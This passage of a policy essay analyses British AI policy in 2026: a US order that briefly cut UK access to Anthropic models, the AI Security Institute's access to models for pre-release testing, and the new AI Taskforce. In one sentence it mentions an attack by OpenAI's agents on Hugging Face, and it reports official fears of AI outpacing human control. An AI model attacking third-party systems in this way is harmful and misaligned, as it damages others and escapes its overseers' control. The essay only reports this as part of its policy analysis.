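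The terms of the order are known mainly from Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, but the government had not published the text, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Anthropic thought there had been a "misunderstanding".

British customers lost access to the two models but kept access to all of Anthropic's others. Lawfare reports that access was restored on 1 July. Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, so British organisations had only three days to come to depend on it. Coleman and Lawrence wanted to show how exposed Britain was, but they did not name a hospital or business that had to stop work.

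American customers also lost access to the models, and for the first two weeks nationality made no practical difference. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported on 27 June that Washington was letting Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms again. Everyone else had to wait a few more days.

It is less certain that AISI lost access. Coleman and Lawrence write that the controls "cut AISI off". Their essay is commentary, not a statement from AISI or Anthropic, but they are probably right, because the order covered foreign nationals in general and had no known exception for government testers. AISI would have kept its results from the earlier version of Mythos, which it tested in April.

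### What British expertise could and could not secure

AISI's access to that earlier version is the best evidence in favour of the 2023 decision to put safety first. The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

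Coleman and Lawrence say AISI got access to the model because of its technical expertise, and a comparison with other American allies supports them. Australia and Canada are equally close intelligence partners and have AI institutes of their own, but Anthropic did not give them the model, so Britain's alliance with the United States cannot fully explain the access. AISI was also larger and better funded than its American counterpart, which was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

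The June order supports a different view, that Britain's access lasted only as long as Washington allowed it. This view became considerably stronger in September, when Anthropic did not give AISI its next model, Mythos 5.1, before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) said it was the first time the company had left the institute out. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described British fears that only Washington would review the most advanced models in future. Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey raised the matter with Prime Minister Andy Burnham in the Commons (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

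The reason emerged about two weeks later. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Officials wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. One official's justification was "Because they're American companies", which did not depend on how well AISI could test the models.

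In May The New York Times had described AISI as a "blueprint" for other governments and reported that the Trump administration was considering rules similar to the British approach. But once the United States wanted to test models before release, it also wanted to be the first to test them.

Kanishka Narayan, by then the AI minister, announced on 12 October that AISI would again test models before release. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and that he credited a summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that people who rely on someone else's technology "have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The AI Council had made a similar point in 2022, when it asked for a British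 model.

Britain's expertise may have helped Narayan's case, since the Americans could benefit from a second team of skilled testers. But neither government published what Britain had offered or whether the companies were under any obligation. The companies' voluntary 2023 pledge was of limited use once their own government wanted something else.

Britain would probably not have been much safer if the 2023 Taskforce had kept its original aims. A British model that cost £100 million in 2023 would have been obsolete by June 2026 and could not have replaced Mythos. Several thousand chips under public control would have been more useful, because the government could have run an open model on them while the American models were unavailable. Public services might then have managed with a weaker model. AISI would still have been unable to test Mythos 5, since testers need the model itself. Without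 the safety work, AISI might never have received the April version either.

Coleman and Lawrence argue that Britain should now seek "leverage", meaning assets that would give Washington or the companies a reason not to cut Britain off. They propose letting American companies build data centres in Britain on favourable terms in return for guaranteed access to their models. They also want critical public systems to be able to switch suppliers, with open models and enough British-controlled computing power as a fallback. Data centres alone would have been weak protection in June, since an American company has to obey an American order wherever its machines are. The fallback is the stronger part of the proposal because it would work even if the bargaining failed.

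### The 2026 AI Taskforce

Burnham's government announced its own AI Taskforce on 24 July, three weeks after Anthropic restored the models. The Cabinet Office told it to direct and carry out the government's whole AI strategy. Its remit was to transform public services, bring growth to every part of the country and lead the adoption of AI in the public sector. These aims, which had been left as policy functions in DSIT in 2023, now belonged to a body close to the Prime Minister.

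Lord Vallance, the chair, reports directly to Burnham. The Taskforce reports to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, and to Narayan, who attends Cabinet. Narayan promised to apply the "urgency and importance of the Vaccines Taskforce" to AI (quoted in Markson, 2026, *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*). The comparison had a stronger basis than in 2023, because Vallance had helped to set up the Vaccine Taskforce, although Kate Bingham ran it.

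Ministers again borrowed the way of working without the precise target. In July they announced no budget, deadline or measure of success for the new body, whereas the April 2023 announcement had offered £100 million and a date for the first pilots. Coleman and Lawrence wanted the Taskforce to have its own protected budget and the power to direct other departments. They warned that it would have failed if it only got civil servants to use Claude "a little more".

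The official in charge is Ollie Ilott, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). He ran the civil service side of the 2023 Taskforce and was a founding director of AISI. Before this appointment, he had already been responsible for both safety and capability work since August 2025, when he became DSIT's interim director general for AI. The UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* lists "AI opportunities" and the AI Security Institute as the two parts of that job.

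AISI moved to the same central unit as the new Taskforce. Narayan leads both and is also responsible for Sovereign AI, according to Government Transformation's *Monthly recap*. In September, Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts as the Prime Minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer, and became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

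### The warnings of October and November

Narayan, the minister responsible for growth through AI, spent much of the autumn talking about AI's dangers. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, he compared the present with the Industrial Revolution (Narayan, 2026). He said Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little until the government appointed four factory inspectors in 1833. He used the story to argue that a state needs experts as well as laws, and he presented AISI's hundred or so specialists as such experts.

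The comparison with factory inspectors supports AISI's existence, but it also shows that AISI's powers are weaker. The inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent, whereas AISI needs a company's permission to test an unreleased model. Narayan did promise to "legislate wherever necessary".

On 29 November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a letter with a much more worrying account, which he had published the next day. They told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This was the independent advice Sunak had wanted in 2023, though Burnham also called the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

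Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He particularly feared that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called for international agreement on four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check their work. The public should also be confident that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands. Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" along these lines.

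Like Sunak in 2023, Burnham spoke to the heads of the leading AI companies, became alarmed, asked the companies to cooperate and looked to an international meeting under British leadership. The bill he mentioned would tighten cyber security rules for essential services and data centres, but the measures he described would not require developers to submit models to AISI. The Commons science committee had already asked DSIT what reporting requirements applied to incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and whether those requirements were adequate.

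In June 2023 Sunak paid for safety with the £100 million that ministers had promised for capability and public services. In 2026 the Prime Minister's Office pointed to another £500 million from the Budget for testing frontier AI, improving cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It did not say how much would go to AISI. As far as ministers have announced, Burnham, unlike Sunak, did not take the money from Sovereign AI or change the AI Taskforce's remit to pay for it.

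### Joined or housed together

The two aims now share a minister and a central unit, and Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee meant to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". Disputes between the two sides can therefore be taken to someone with authority over both.

Work on sovereign AI and AI safety has also begun to overlap in cyber security. One of the Sovereign AI competitions pays British companies to develop ways of testing AI agents, safety work that might become profitable. Narayan said in October that two pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses, and he set up a separate team to protect government systems, as Stan reported. A suspected AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November made the connection more urgent, because officials defending a benefits system against such attacks need to know what the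 latest models can do and to have one they can use themselves.

Elsewhere the arrangement looks more like two separate programmes housed together. AISI tests models and the Taskforce promotes their use, but ministers have not announced a rule requiring departments to consider AISI's findings before adopting a model. They have not said whether Sovereign AI should favour investments that would keep public services running if American models became unavailable again. Nor have they publicly made American companies' access to British contracts, data or data-centre sites conditional on access for British testers. So far the government has mostly brought together the people who could make such decisions, which would link the two aims by making progress on one depend on the other.
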